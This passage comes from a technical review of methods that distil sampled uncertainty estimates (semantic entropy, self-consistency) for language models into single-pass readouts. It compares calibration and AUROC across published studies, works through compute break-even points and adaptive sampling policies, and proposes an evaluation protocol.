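One call to the trained model gave better calibration than three separate samples, the number used to make its labels. But its ECE was about twice that of 100 samples on both tests, whereas the BASC readout had matched 100 samples. An isotonic correction like BASC's might also reduce *Dist²ill*'s error on problems like those in training.

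Reading three solutions instead of one gives a user no better chance of seeing the right answer. An ordinary single answer was correct on 84.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while the three answers from *Dist²ill* included a correct one on only 82.8%. The three answers also did worse on AIME, though only by two problems. Zhao and colleagues describe accuracy as largely preserved, which is fair for MATH-500.

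The main tables don't include AUROC, so they can't show how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. A single call also generates several full solutions, so the method is only loosely a single pass.

### Learning the list from an answer key

A model can also learn to give several answers and their probabilities without copying its own samples. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning to give three answers and a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the Brier score of the confidences. This method requires an answer key, but it can lower the model's confidence in a mistake that appears in every sample, whereas self-distillation would reinforce the mistake.

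Puri and colleagues compared this with drawing three samples from a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be acceptable, the average number of correct answers per case rose from 0.65 to 0.77, but the accuracy of the first answer fell from 55% to 43%. On programming problems, the average number of correct programs rose from 0.89 to 1.38, and the accuracy of the first program rose from 27% to 48%.

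Their results also suggest a problem for self-distillation, because a student can learn few alternatives from a model that has already lost most of its variety. Across the medical cases, only about half of the single-answer model's three samples were distinct. Puri and colleagues attribute this kind of repetition to reinforcement learning that rewards only one best answer.

### A Bayesian teacher for fixed options

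When a question has a fixed set of options, a model can give the probability of each one without sampling any text. For such questions, *Dist²ill* instead averages over uncertainty in the model's weights. Its teacher is a LoRA adapter trained with BLoB, which learns an average and a spread for each weight instead of a single value. Zhao and colleagues draw 100 sets of weights, average their predictions, and train an ordinary adapter to reproduce the average. The student learns the average prediction but not how much the 100 predictions disagree, so this is the older kind of ensemble distillation, despite the name "distributional distillation".

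Copying the average from the start made training unstable. Zhao and colleagues therefore started by training on the correct answers and shifted to the teacher's probabilities over the first 1,000 steps, so this version needs an answer key. For four smaller datasets, they doubled the number of questions by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with six datasets. The table shows ECE in per cent. The last column gives the lowest ECE among the other methods, including the teacher.

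| Dataset | Ordinary adapter | Teacher, 10 draws | Student | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 17.02 | 9.93 | 9.24 | 4.18 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 13.83 | 4.28 | 2.37 | 3.50 |
| ARC Challenge | 16.35 | 5.41 | 4.76 | 5.41 |
| ARC Easy | 7.00 | 2.70 | 4.49 | 2.44 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.77 | 2.91 | 2.55 | 2.67 |
| BoolQ | 8.69 | 2.58 | 2.34 | 1.93 |

Zhao and colleagues write that the student has the best ECE on all six datasets, but in their own results this is true for only three: WinoGrande medium, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA. Some of the leads are smaller than the variation between runs. The student beat its teacher on five datasets, although the teacher used 10 draws in this comparison and the student had learned from 100. The clearest improvement is over an ordinary adapter, which also needs only one pass. The student had a lower ECE than the adapter on every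 dataset, with accuracy within about two points.

Calibration also improved on unfamiliar questions. Zhao and colleagues trained the student on OpenBookQA and tested it on the two ARC datasets and on university-level chemistry and physics. On all four, its ECE was less than half that of the ordinary adapter (13.74% against 32.46% in chemistry, for example), but its accuracy was two to six points lower. These results again include no AUROC, so they don't show whether the student also ranks answers better.

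## What distillation costs and when it pays

With distillation, the developer pays for labelling (generating the samples and deciding which ones match), for training, and for any computation the readout adds to each live query. Whether this is cheaper than sampling depends mainly on how many queries the readout serves before the developer has to replace it.

### The break-even point

Suppose a developer samples N answers to each of M training questions, and the readout then saves n generations per live query, beyond the one answer the user receives. The savings cover the cost of the sampling after

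M × N / n

queries. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, or 20,000 in all. If the system would otherwise draw ten extra samples per query, it breaks even after 2,000 queries. (If one of the ten samples doubles as the user's answer, n is 9 and the figure is about 2,200.) Cacioli's labels required an answer key, so the live alternative here is ten-sample agreement, which is a different signal.

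For Semantic Self-Distillation, Phillips and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions, or 128,000 in all. The break-even point is 4,000 queries if the alternative is 32 live samples per query, and 12,800 if it is ten. Whenever live sampling would use as many samples per query as the labels used per question, the break-even point equals the number of training questions.

BASC learns from pairs of answers, so it needs much less sampling. Zollo and colleagues used 400 questions, half to train the probe and half to fit the isotonic correction. With two answers to each, that makes 800 generations, the same number that live sampling would use for 80 queries at ten samples each, or for 8 queries at the 100 samples used in their main comparison. Drawing five answers per question for the probe raises the total to 1,400 generations. This increases AUROC from 0.685 to 0.708 but hardly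 changes ECE.

They also tried correcting token probabilities directly, without a probe, for the same 800 generations. This gave a lower ECE (0.069, against 0.083 with the probe) but an AUROC of only 0.647. It also transferred badly between the two mathematics datasets, with an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of uncorrected token probabilities.

The table applies the rule to the other methods too, always assuming that the readout saves ten generations per query.

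| Method | Questions × samples | Generations | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASC, two answers per question | 400 × 2 | 800 | 80 |
| Semantic entropy probe | about 2,000 × 10 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Written confidence on Gemma 3 4B | 2,000 × 10 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | 4,000 × 32 | 128,000 | 12,800 |
| Self-Calibration | 18,000 × 32 | 576,000 | 57,600 |
| Uncertainty Distillation | 20,000 × 100 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
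| EliCal, first stage | 568,000 × 20 | 11,360,000 | 1,136,000 |

The researchers chose these budgets, and some could have been much smaller. EliCal did almost as well with two samples per question, which would reduce its total to 1.1 million. The methods also differ in scope, since Zollo and colleagues fitted a separate readout for each model and dataset, while EliCal uses a single readout for ten datasets.

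### Matching, training and relabelling

The formula leaves out the compute needed to match answers, which is small for reasoning models. Zollo and colleagues estimate that checking entailment in both directions takes about 19 billion arithmetic operations, or half a millisecond on one A100 graphics processor. Their Qwen3 models averaged between 534 and 1,741 tokens per factual question, so one check took between 0.06% and 3% of the compute for one response.

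When answers are short, comparing them can take more computation than generating them. A 4-billion-parameter model needs roughly 80 billion operations to write ten tokens, excluding the prompt, so ten answers take 800 billion. Checking all 45 pairs for matches takes another 855 billion. With 32 answers there are 496 pairs, and checking them takes more than three times as many operations as generation. Comparing each new answer with just one member of each existing group reduces the number of checks, especially when most answers agree. Self-consistency avoids checking every pair by comparing the samples only with the delivered answer. Semantic Self-Distillation needs one embedding per sample for its training targets.

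Fitting a linear probe takes almost no compute compared with the sampling. Fine-tuning takes more, but Cacioli's run fit on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The run went through 2,000 examples three times, and a training pass takes two to three times the arithmetic of an ordinary one, so training used about as much arithmetic as 12,000 to 18,000 of the sampled answers. Training runs faster than this suggests because it processes all the tokens of an example at once. Fine-tuning may also lower accuracy, as it did by 7.5 points on Gemma. A count of generations leaves out this loss, as well as the GPT model that Zhao and colleagues use to shorten the three solutions they sample per problem for *Dist²ill*.

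The developer may have to relabel whenever the model is updated. The labels describe samples from one version of a model, and a probe reads that version's hidden states, so an update can make both out of date. The readout therefore has to break even before the developer replaces the model. If that happens every 90 days, breaking even at 2,000 queries requires about 22 queries a day, which almost any service would exceed. EliCal's break-even point of 1.1 million queries requires about 12,600 a day. If only the mix of questions has changed, the developer can repeat BASC's isotonic step, which takes 400 generations.

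Some developers already have the samples. Phillips and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generates many responses per prompt, so producing labels from them would take little extra compute. But the model changes during training, and only the last responses come from a model close to the final version.

### Why the saving is not always tenfold

*Dist²ill*'s classification student uses one pass where competing Bayesian methods use ten, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a tenfold improvement in efficiency. That is fair for classification, where one pass gives the whole answer, but the improvement can be much smaller for generated text.

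Sampling takes less compute when the samples share the work of processing the prompt. Phillips and colleagues count the compute for S samples as S times the combined length of the prompt and answer, but a serving system can process the prompt once and reuse the stored computations. For a question about a 1,000-token passage with a ten-token answer, producing one answer involves 1,010 tokens. Adding ten samples brings the total to 1,110, about 10% more.

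Samples can also run in parallel. Generating one token at a time leaves much of a processor idle, because the machine spends most of its time moving the model's weights through memory. Ten samples in a batch share each of those transfers, so on a machine with spare capacity the user waits only for the longest sample. On a busy server, the extra samples take capacity from other users, which lowers throughput. Phillips and colleagues present sampling as too slow for interactive use, but they infer this from operation counts and don't time parallel samples.

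A method that makes a single call may generate more text in that call. The table gives the average output length in tokens for Zhao and colleagues' two Qwen3 models.

| Method | MATH-500, 4B | MATH-500, 8B | AIME, 4B | AIME, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 754 | 825 | 2,320 | 2,582 |
| Dist²ill | 1,013 | 1,058 | 1,917 | 1,693 |
| Three separate samples | 2,057 | 2,669 | 7,694 | 8,049 |

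On MATH-500, the 4-billion-parameter model generated 34% more tokens with *Dist²ill* than for an ordinary answer. That was about half as many as for three samples, rather than the third one would expect from counting calls. *Dist²ill* uses 1,044 fewer tokens per query than three samples, so after about two queries it saves as many tokens as it took to label one training problem (the formula gives 1.5).

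On AIME, *Dist²ill*'s output contained several solutions but was shorter than a single ordinary answer, most likely because the model had trained on shortened solutions. A developer could shorten ordinary answers in the same way, so this part of the saving should not be attributed to distilling the probabilities.

Having a model write out its confidence can also take a lot of compute. Stating a figure at the end of the answer adds a few tokens, but when Zollo and colleagues asked for it in a separate request, their reasoning models produced a second full response, including the reasoning.

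### Sampling less

The comparison so far has assumed ten samples per query, but a developer can also sample more efficiently. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) estimates semantic entropy by Bayesian methods. The estimate starts from a prior belief about how probability divides among meanings and is updated with each sample. It also uses the fact that a meaning is at least as probable as all its observed wordings combined. If the first sample is "Canberra", with a probability of 0.95, and the question has at most five possible answers, that one sample is enough to establish that the entropy can't exceed 0.27 nats.

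The method keeps sampling until the remaining uncertainty about the entropy is small enough, so difficult questions get more samples. Across three models and four datasets, it reached the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples on average. The advantage was largest with very few samples. For Llama 3.2 3B on trivia, AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.768 with two samples per question and from 0.775 to 0.792 with five. But with two samples from Mistral Small 24B on SQuAD, it scored 0.667, lower than a simpler score, the log-probability of a single answer, at 0.698.

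Cutting ten samples per query by 41% leaves about six, which raises the break-even point for a 20,000-generation readout from 2,000 queries to about 3,400. But the Bayesian method also requires generating answers offline. Ciosek and colleagues used 200 training questions to estimate how many distinct meanings the answers to a question tend to have, and their dataset held 100 answers to each. That is also 20,000 generations, though fewer might have been enough.

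Reasoning models offer an option that takes even less compute. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested three models on 17 tasks and averaged two scores: the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, and the confidence the model writes after those answers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Answers | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
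| Written confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Written confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and written confidence across two answers did better than using either score alone across eight. Agreement between two answers can take only two values, so it leaves many ties, which written confidence breaks. The mathematics average depends partly on AIME, which has only 60 problems, but the pattern is the same in the other two fields.

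This is a serious alternative to distillation. It requires one extra generation per query, so a readout that replaces it saves at most half of the generation compute, and a readout that took 20,000 generations to train must handle 20,000 queries to make up for them. The study didn't include a trained readout, so it doesn't show which would rank answers better. The combination also depends on the model's written confidence being informative. In Zollo and colleagues' tests, written confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.635, even after they had chosen the best of ten prompts.

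Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, try to estimate uncertainty without completing even one generation. For each token the model writes, they add up the largest positive logits, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. They keep the tokens with the largest sums and stop generating once that set has stayed the same for a fixed number of steps. The uncertainty score is the average of the sums in the set. On three question-answering datasets, this score was the best or close to the best for most of the models they tested, although they give only an informal reason why large logits should indicate errors.

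Stopping generation early saves compute only when the system withholds the answer or sends the question elsewhere. If it rejects 30% of queries after generating a fifth of each answer, it saves 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, of its generation compute.

Zhu and colleagues also distil this score into MetaUE, a small network on top of a separate text encoder that takes only the question as input. Each training label requires at most one generation, and scoring a question at inference requires one pass of the encoder. MetaUE was competitive in only some settings, and because it is trained to predict a single-generation score, it does not learn how much repeated answers agree.

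### Letting the readout decide what to sample

A developer can combine a readout with sampling by scoring every query with the readout and sampling only where the score leaves real doubt. If a share p of queries gets n extra samples each, the system runs an average of 1 + pn generations per query.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 queries, its model answers 7,500 of them correctly, and the readout sorts them as follows:

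| Readout's confidence | Correct | Wrong | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,600 | 400 | Deliver |
| Middle | 2,100 | 900 | Draw ten samples |
| Low | 800 | 1,200 | Withhold |

Suppose also that the agreement check on the ten samples accepts 80% of the correct answers in the middle group and 30% of the wrong ones. The system then delivers 6,280 correct answers and 670 wrong ones, an error rate of 9.6%. Without sampling, it could deliver either the high group alone, with 4,600 correct answers and an 8% error rate, or the high and middle groups together, with 6,700 correct answers and a 16% error rate.

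The policy uses 40,000 generations, compared with 110,000 for sampling every query. This saves seven generations per query, so a readout that requires 20,000 generations up front offsets them after about 2,900 queries. Recovering each correct answer from the middle group takes about 18 extra generations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the system would otherwise do with the question.

The result depends on how well agreement ranks answers within the middle group. AUROC on all queries usually overstates this because it includes many easy pairs that the readout has already separated. The developer should therefore measure the sampled signal on middle-group questions alone.

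The adaptive method of Ciosek and colleagues and rules that stop repeated sampling early work similarly, but they decide from the samples drawn so far. A trained readout can decide sooner. If it runs on the prompt, the system can start the extra samples alongside the answer, so users in the middle group wait little longer than the others.

The policy never samples the 400 wrong answers in the high group. Sampling would catch some of these errors but miss those the model repeats every time. The developer can monitor them by also sampling a random 2% of the high group, which takes 1,000 generations here. If agreement in that sample starts to fall, the questions or the model have probably changed. The random sample also supplies new labels for recalibrating the readout. Labels from the middle group alone would be a poor basis for this, because they cover only questions on which the readout was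 unsure.

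## How much discrimination survives, and why some is lost

A readout's AUROC is hard to judge without the AUROC of the samples it replaces. Retained discrimination compares the two after subtracting 0.5, the score of random guessing:

R = (AUROC of the readout − 0.5) / (AUROC of the sampled signal − 0.5)

A readout with R = 1 ranks answers as well as the samples do, and one with R = 0 ranks them no better than chance. If sampling has an AUROC of 0.80 and the readout has 0.65, AUROC has fallen by only 19%, but subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from both scores shows that the readout has lost half of sampling's advantage over chance.

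### The published pairs

Few studies report AUROC for both a readout and the signal it learned from. In the table below, the 32-sample figures come from Phillips and colleagues, the ten-sample entropy figures from *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, the EliCal figures from Ni and colleagues, the 100-sample figures from Zollo and colleagues, and the last row from Cacioli. Every row except the last is an average over several models.

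| Sampled signal | Readout | Test questions | AUROC, signal | AUROC, readout | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 32 samples | Linear probe | TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy, 32 samples | Linear probe | MMLU | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | Linear probe | TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | Linear probe | MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.54 |
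| Embedding dispersion, 32 samples | SSD student | TriviaQA | 0.699 | 0.708 | 1.05 |
| Embedding dispersion, 32 samples | SSD student | MMLU | 0.647 | 0.623 | 0.84 |
| Agreement, 20 samples | EliCal, first stage | Five familiar datasets | 0.749 | 0.717 | 0.87 |
| Self-consistency, 100 samples | BASC readout | Five datasets | 0.836 | 0.708 | 0.62 |
| Success rate, 10 samples | Written confidence, Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.999 | 0.774 | 0.55 (not comparable) |

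Measured from chance (an AUROC of 0.5), the loss of discrimination in Cacioli's Gemma experiment is 45%, twice the 22.5% he reports. But the success rate requires an answer key, and fine-tuning changed the model's answers, so the success rate and the written confidence ranked different sets of answers. Agreement between samples requires no answer key. If it ranks Gemma's answers as well as it ranked other models' answers on TriviaQA (an AUROC of 0.765 to 0.902), the written confidence retained between 68% and 103% of agreement's discrimination above chance.

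Averages hide large differences between models. On TriviaQA, the entropy-trained probes of Phillips and colleagues retained 0.99 of sampled entropy's above-chance discrimination for Qwen3 4B, but only 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which sampling worked best. On MMLU, the values range from 0.66 to 1.36. The highest is again for Qwen3 4B, where sampled entropy had an AUROC of only 0.605. Because the ratio divides by the margin above chance, here 0.105, a small error in either AUROC changes it a lot.

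The table can't show which signal is easiest to distil, because the studies differ in too many other ways. The BASC readout learned from 400 questions, the 32-sample entropy probes from 4,000 and EliCal from 568,000. Estimates from a hundred samples are also a higher standard to match than estimates from ten.

### Beating a weak teacher

The SSD student has the only value above 1, because its teacher's signal is weaker than semantic entropy. Semantic entropy, calculated from the same 32 answers, scored 0.804 on TriviaQA. Measured against semantic entropy, the student retained only 0.68 on TriviaQA, and its value on MMLU falls from 0.84 to 0.75. A developer who has 32 samples can calculate either signal, so it is fairer to compare the student with the stronger one.

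On TriviaQA, the student also beat embedding dispersion for all seven models on the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on whether the answers with the highest risk scores are wrong. The student averaged 0.607, embedding dispersion 0.558, and semantic entropy 0.733.

The share of discrimination a readout retains also depends on how many samples it is compared against. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, self-consistency on psychology questions had an average AUROC of 0.633 with two samples, 0.700 with five and 0.725 with eight. Combining it with written confidence over the eight samples gave 0.786. Measured as AUROC above 0.5, a hypothetical readout scoring 0.69 on these questions would retain 1.43 of the two-sample signal, 0.95 of the five-sample signal, 0.84 of the eight-sample signal and 0.66 of the combination. Anyone who claims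 that a readout matches sampling should therefore say which signal it matches and how many samples that signal used.

### The best a readout can learn

Let S be the value that the sampled signal would have with unlimited samples, and let h be the hidden state the readout receives. If training minimises squared error, the best possible readout outputs

m(h) = E[S | h]

which is the average signal over all cases with that hidden state. The variance of the signal splits into two parts:

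Var(S) = Var(m(h)) + E[Var(S | h)]

The readout can reproduce only the first part. It gives the same score to all cases with the same hidden state, so it cannot reproduce the second part, which is the variation among those cases.

An invented example shows how this affects calibration and discrimination. Half of a model's answers have a self-consistency of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Accuracy equals self-consistency, so 60% of the answers are correct. Two hidden states, A and B, are equally common. Three quarters of the answers with state A have the higher self-consistency, as do one quarter of those with state B. The best readout gives A a score of 0.75 and B a score of 0.45.

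| | Sampled signal | Best readout |
|---|---|---|
| Possible scores | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.75 and 0.45 |
| Accuracy at each score | 90% and 30% | 75% and 45% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The readout is perfectly calibrated but retains only half of the discrimination. Averaging over a group preserves calibration because the average is still correct for the group as a whole, but it harms the ranking because answers with very different self-consistency get the same score. This is the main reason distillation preserves calibration better than discrimination.

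Zollo and colleagues found the same pattern: their readout matched 100-sample self-consistency on ECE but had a clearly worse Brier score (0.159 against 0.125).

Good calibration is therefore poor evidence of good ranking, including in models not trained to reproduce a sampled signal. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested three single-pass confidence scores on 80 models, using a harder version of MMLU. ECE and AUROC were only weakly correlated across the models, and almost uncorrelated when a second model inferred the confidence from hedging words such as "probably".

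### What one hidden state leaves out

In principle, a readout could predict semantic entropy perfectly, because the prompt, the model's weights and the sampling settings determine the probability of every possible answer, and therefore the entropy. Sampling only estimates this entropy. A program could calculate it exactly by working through all the possible answers, but this would take far more compute than drawing ten samples.

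A probe usually receives the hidden state from one position and one layer, whereas a model writing an answer uses stored computations from every position in the prompt and every layer. At the end of the question, the last layer's hidden state fully determines the probabilities of the first answer token, but later tokens also depend on the rest of the stored computations. If every answer begins with "The capital is", the first token's probabilities are the same whether the model always continues with Canberra or often continues with Sydney. Probes do predict entropy, so hidden states evidently contain some information about later tokens, but one vector may not contain all of it.

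The probe may also fail to extract information that the hidden state contains. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and a small network may need more than a few thousand examples to learn a complicated function. Phillips and colleagues attributed their students' limits to the hidden state, but their Qwen3 4B results suggest otherwise. On TriviaQA, the SSD student scored 0.699, while a linear probe trained on entropy labels from the same layer scored 0.783, within 0.003 of sampled entropy's score. The hidden state therefore contained enough information to rank this model's answers well, but the student did not learn to use it. A larger network won't fix this if the problem is the training targets or the number of questions.

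### Fidelity to the teacher

Phillips and colleagues also measured how closely each student reproduced its teacher's ordering of questions. They define fidelity as the rank correlation, over 1,000 test questions, between the student's entropy and the dispersion of the sampled answers. Across models and student settings on TriviaQA, fidelity and AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.65, so students that matched their teacher's ordering more closely were usually better at detecting wrong answers.

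For three models, they give averages over sixteen student settings:

| Model | Fidelity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.597 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.418 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.315 | 0.660 |

When the students used three layers instead of one, fidelity rose to 0.634 for Ministral and fell to 0.196 for Qwen3 4B, and AUROC moved in the same direction. This supports a link between fidelity and AUROC, but the overall correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem because it includes many students of the same few models, and those models differ in other ways that could affect both measures.

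A student can also follow its teacher closely and still discriminate poorly if the teacher is weak. Low fidelity is not always harmful, since the best student for Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.737, well above its teacher's 0.666, although fidelity for that model was modest. Fidelity can be measured without an answer key. Phillips and colleagues recommend checking it on held-out questions before deployment and rejecting a student that fails to follow its teacher.

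### How a readout can beat its own labels

A value of R above 1 can be genuine, because the sampled signal for a live question includes that question's sampling error, while a readout trained on many noisy labels averages such errors out.

In the invented example, suppose the developer labels each training answer with a single comparison, as BASC can. One comparison used directly to score a new answer has an AUROC of 0.69. If the hidden states separated the two kinds of answer perfectly, a readout trained on these labels would learn the values 0.9 and 0.3 and reach an AUROC of 0.81, which gives R = 1.67. With the less informative states A and B, the readout reaches only 0.66, slightly below the single comparison. Training averages out noise in the labels but can't add information that the hidden state lacks.

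The readout that Ni and colleagues trained on two-sample labels outperformed those labels, with an R of 1.15.

Averaging over questions with similar hidden states can also help when all the samples for a question agree and drawing more would not help. Phillips and colleagues describe this smoothing effect. It improves the ranking if the model is often wrong on the similar questions, but it also raises the risk score of some questions that the model always answers correctly. The average E[S | h] is the best prediction of the sampled signal, so a readout can't predict that signal better, but it may be able to predict correctness better than E[S | h] does.

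### Dividing up the gap

Zollo and colleagues trained a second readout on correctness labels, which helps show where the loss comes from. The agreement-trained readout scores 0.128 below 100-sample self-consistency. Training on correctness labels still leaves a gap of 0.104, so the other 0.024 comes from using agreement labels. The table shows the same subtraction for the probes of Phillips and colleagues, where the sampled signal is semantic entropy.

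| Test | Total gap | Remaining with correctness labels | From the choice of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine reasoning models, five datasets | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.024 |
| Seven models, TriviaQA | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Seven models, MMLU | 0.035 | −0.016 | 0.051 |

In the first two rows, most of the gap remains whichever labels the developer uses. On MMLU, the correctness-trained probe beats the sampled signal, so the choice of label more than explains the gap. Entropy is a weak guide to correctness on these questions, and a probe trained directly on correctness avoids that weakness.

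The 0.104 is not a strict limit on what a single pass can achieve. The probe was linear and had thousands of inputs but only 200 training questions. Using five answers per training question instead of two raised AUROC by 0.023, almost as much as switching to correctness labels did, so the readout was probably still short of data. The isotonic step also creates ties, because 200 questions allow at most about 30 confidence levels. The correctness-trained readout used the same kind of probe and the same small set of questions, so its remaining gap includes the effects of limited data and a simple model, as well as any information missing from the hidden state.

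EliCal is direct evidence that a readout can do better. After its second stage, its R for Qwen2.5 7B on familiar datasets was 1.46.

The BASC readout ranked answers about as well from another model's hidden states as from the answering model's own. It may therefore also have missed much of what is specific to the answering model, which repeated sampling measures directly.

### Variance lost from single responses

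In ordinary knowledge distillation, a smaller model learns to write a larger model's answers, but it may not learn how much those answers vary. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained ten copies of DistilGPT2 on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions, using one sampled answer per question. The copies understated GPT-2's variance. They explain that a model trained on only one draw from a distribution with several peaks learns one of the peaks.

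They support this with a theorem about entropy, which assumes that the students' average distribution is no more spread out than the teacher's. Because the average entropy of several distributions can't exceed the entropy of their average, the students must then be at least as narrow as the teacher on average. Cui and Pei didn't prove the assumption, but they checked it using the variance of answer embeddings in place of entropy, and it held for at least 99.96% of prompts at every temperature they tried.

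A student can learn the correct spread from one sampled answer per question if it pools many similar questions, just as BASC learns from single comparisons. This works because the loss on one sampled answer, averaged over the teacher's possible answers, equals the loss on the whole distribution. A flexible student is likely to learn too narrow a spread when it memorises the one answer it saw for each question.

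In another of Cui and Pei's experiments, twenty students trained on identical teacher answers varied slightly more than the teacher. They say this is because fixing the answers removes the teacher's randomness, so the theorem doesn't apply. This explanation doesn't fully reconcile the two results, because each student in the first experiment also trained on one fixed set of answers.

For uncertainty estimation, it matters more whether a student's answers vary on the same questions as its teacher's. Cui and Pei sampled ten answers per prompt from both and compared the spread. Differences in the teacher's spread explained only 7% of the differences in the student's when training used one response per question, and 14% when it used five. A student trained on reference answers instead of the teacher's responses did about as well (15%). The models were small and old, and there was only one dataset,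 but the result is a reason to be wary of sampling from a distilled model to estimate the original's uncertainty.

### A test protocol

A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing the readout and the sampled signal together, in eight steps.

1. Use the same questions for both scores, and keep them out of every earlier decision. That includes the choice of layer and network size as well as the training.

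2. Score the same answers. *LProp* (2026) does this when it compares semantic entropy from ten samples with a probe that predicts it, and it also applies the same calibration procedure to both. After fine-tuning, both scores should come from the fine-tuned model and rank its new answers.

3. Calculate the sampled signal without an answer key, using as many samples as the system could afford in live use. The answer key should serve only to mark the delivered answers. If the same samples yield a stronger signal than the one used for training, report R against that signal too.

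4. Give a paired interval for the difference. AUROC is an estimate, and *SENECA* (2026) accordingly reports 95% intervals for each method. For a comparison, one can resample the questions many times and recalculate both AUROCs and R each time. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe beat an entropy baseline by 0.033 on 135 groups of test problems, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. Even 1,000 questions leave some doubt. With AUROCs of 0.80 for sampling and 0.76 for the readout, R is 0.87, with an interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.97 if the errors in the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5.

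5. Train a control on shuffled labels, as Cacioli did. An AUROC well above 0.5 suggests a leak or a mistake in the test. A second control can shuffle labels only within each subject and question format. Its AUROC shows how much a readout can achieve by recognising the type of question.

6. Check response length. Besides including length as a baseline, the developer should compare the readout with sampling among answers of similar length. The marking can depend on length too. Zollo and colleagues count a factual answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or the reference contains it, which gives a long answer more chances to match. Phillips and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and they cite earlier work that found this method the least biased by length among common ones.

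7. Repeat the test on a different kind of question, and recalculate the sampled signal there. For the three SSD students that Phillips and colleagues transferred from TriviaQA to MMLU, the average AUROC was only 0.05 lower than for students trained on MMLU, but R was 0.60 instead of 0.93. Zollo and colleagues give ECE and Brier scores for their transfer tests but no AUROC, so one can't calculate R for them.

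8. Compare accuracy at fixed coverage, where coverage is the share of questions the system answers. The developer should choose levels such as 50%, 80% and 95% in advance and break ties at random, since a readout with two values can't otherwise reach most levels. The selective-answering curves of Zollo and colleagues leave out 100-sample self-consistency, so they don't show how much of its benefit the readout keeps. In the invented example, both scores have an ECE of 0, but at 50% coverage the system would be right 90% of the time with the sampled signal and 75% of the time with the readout.
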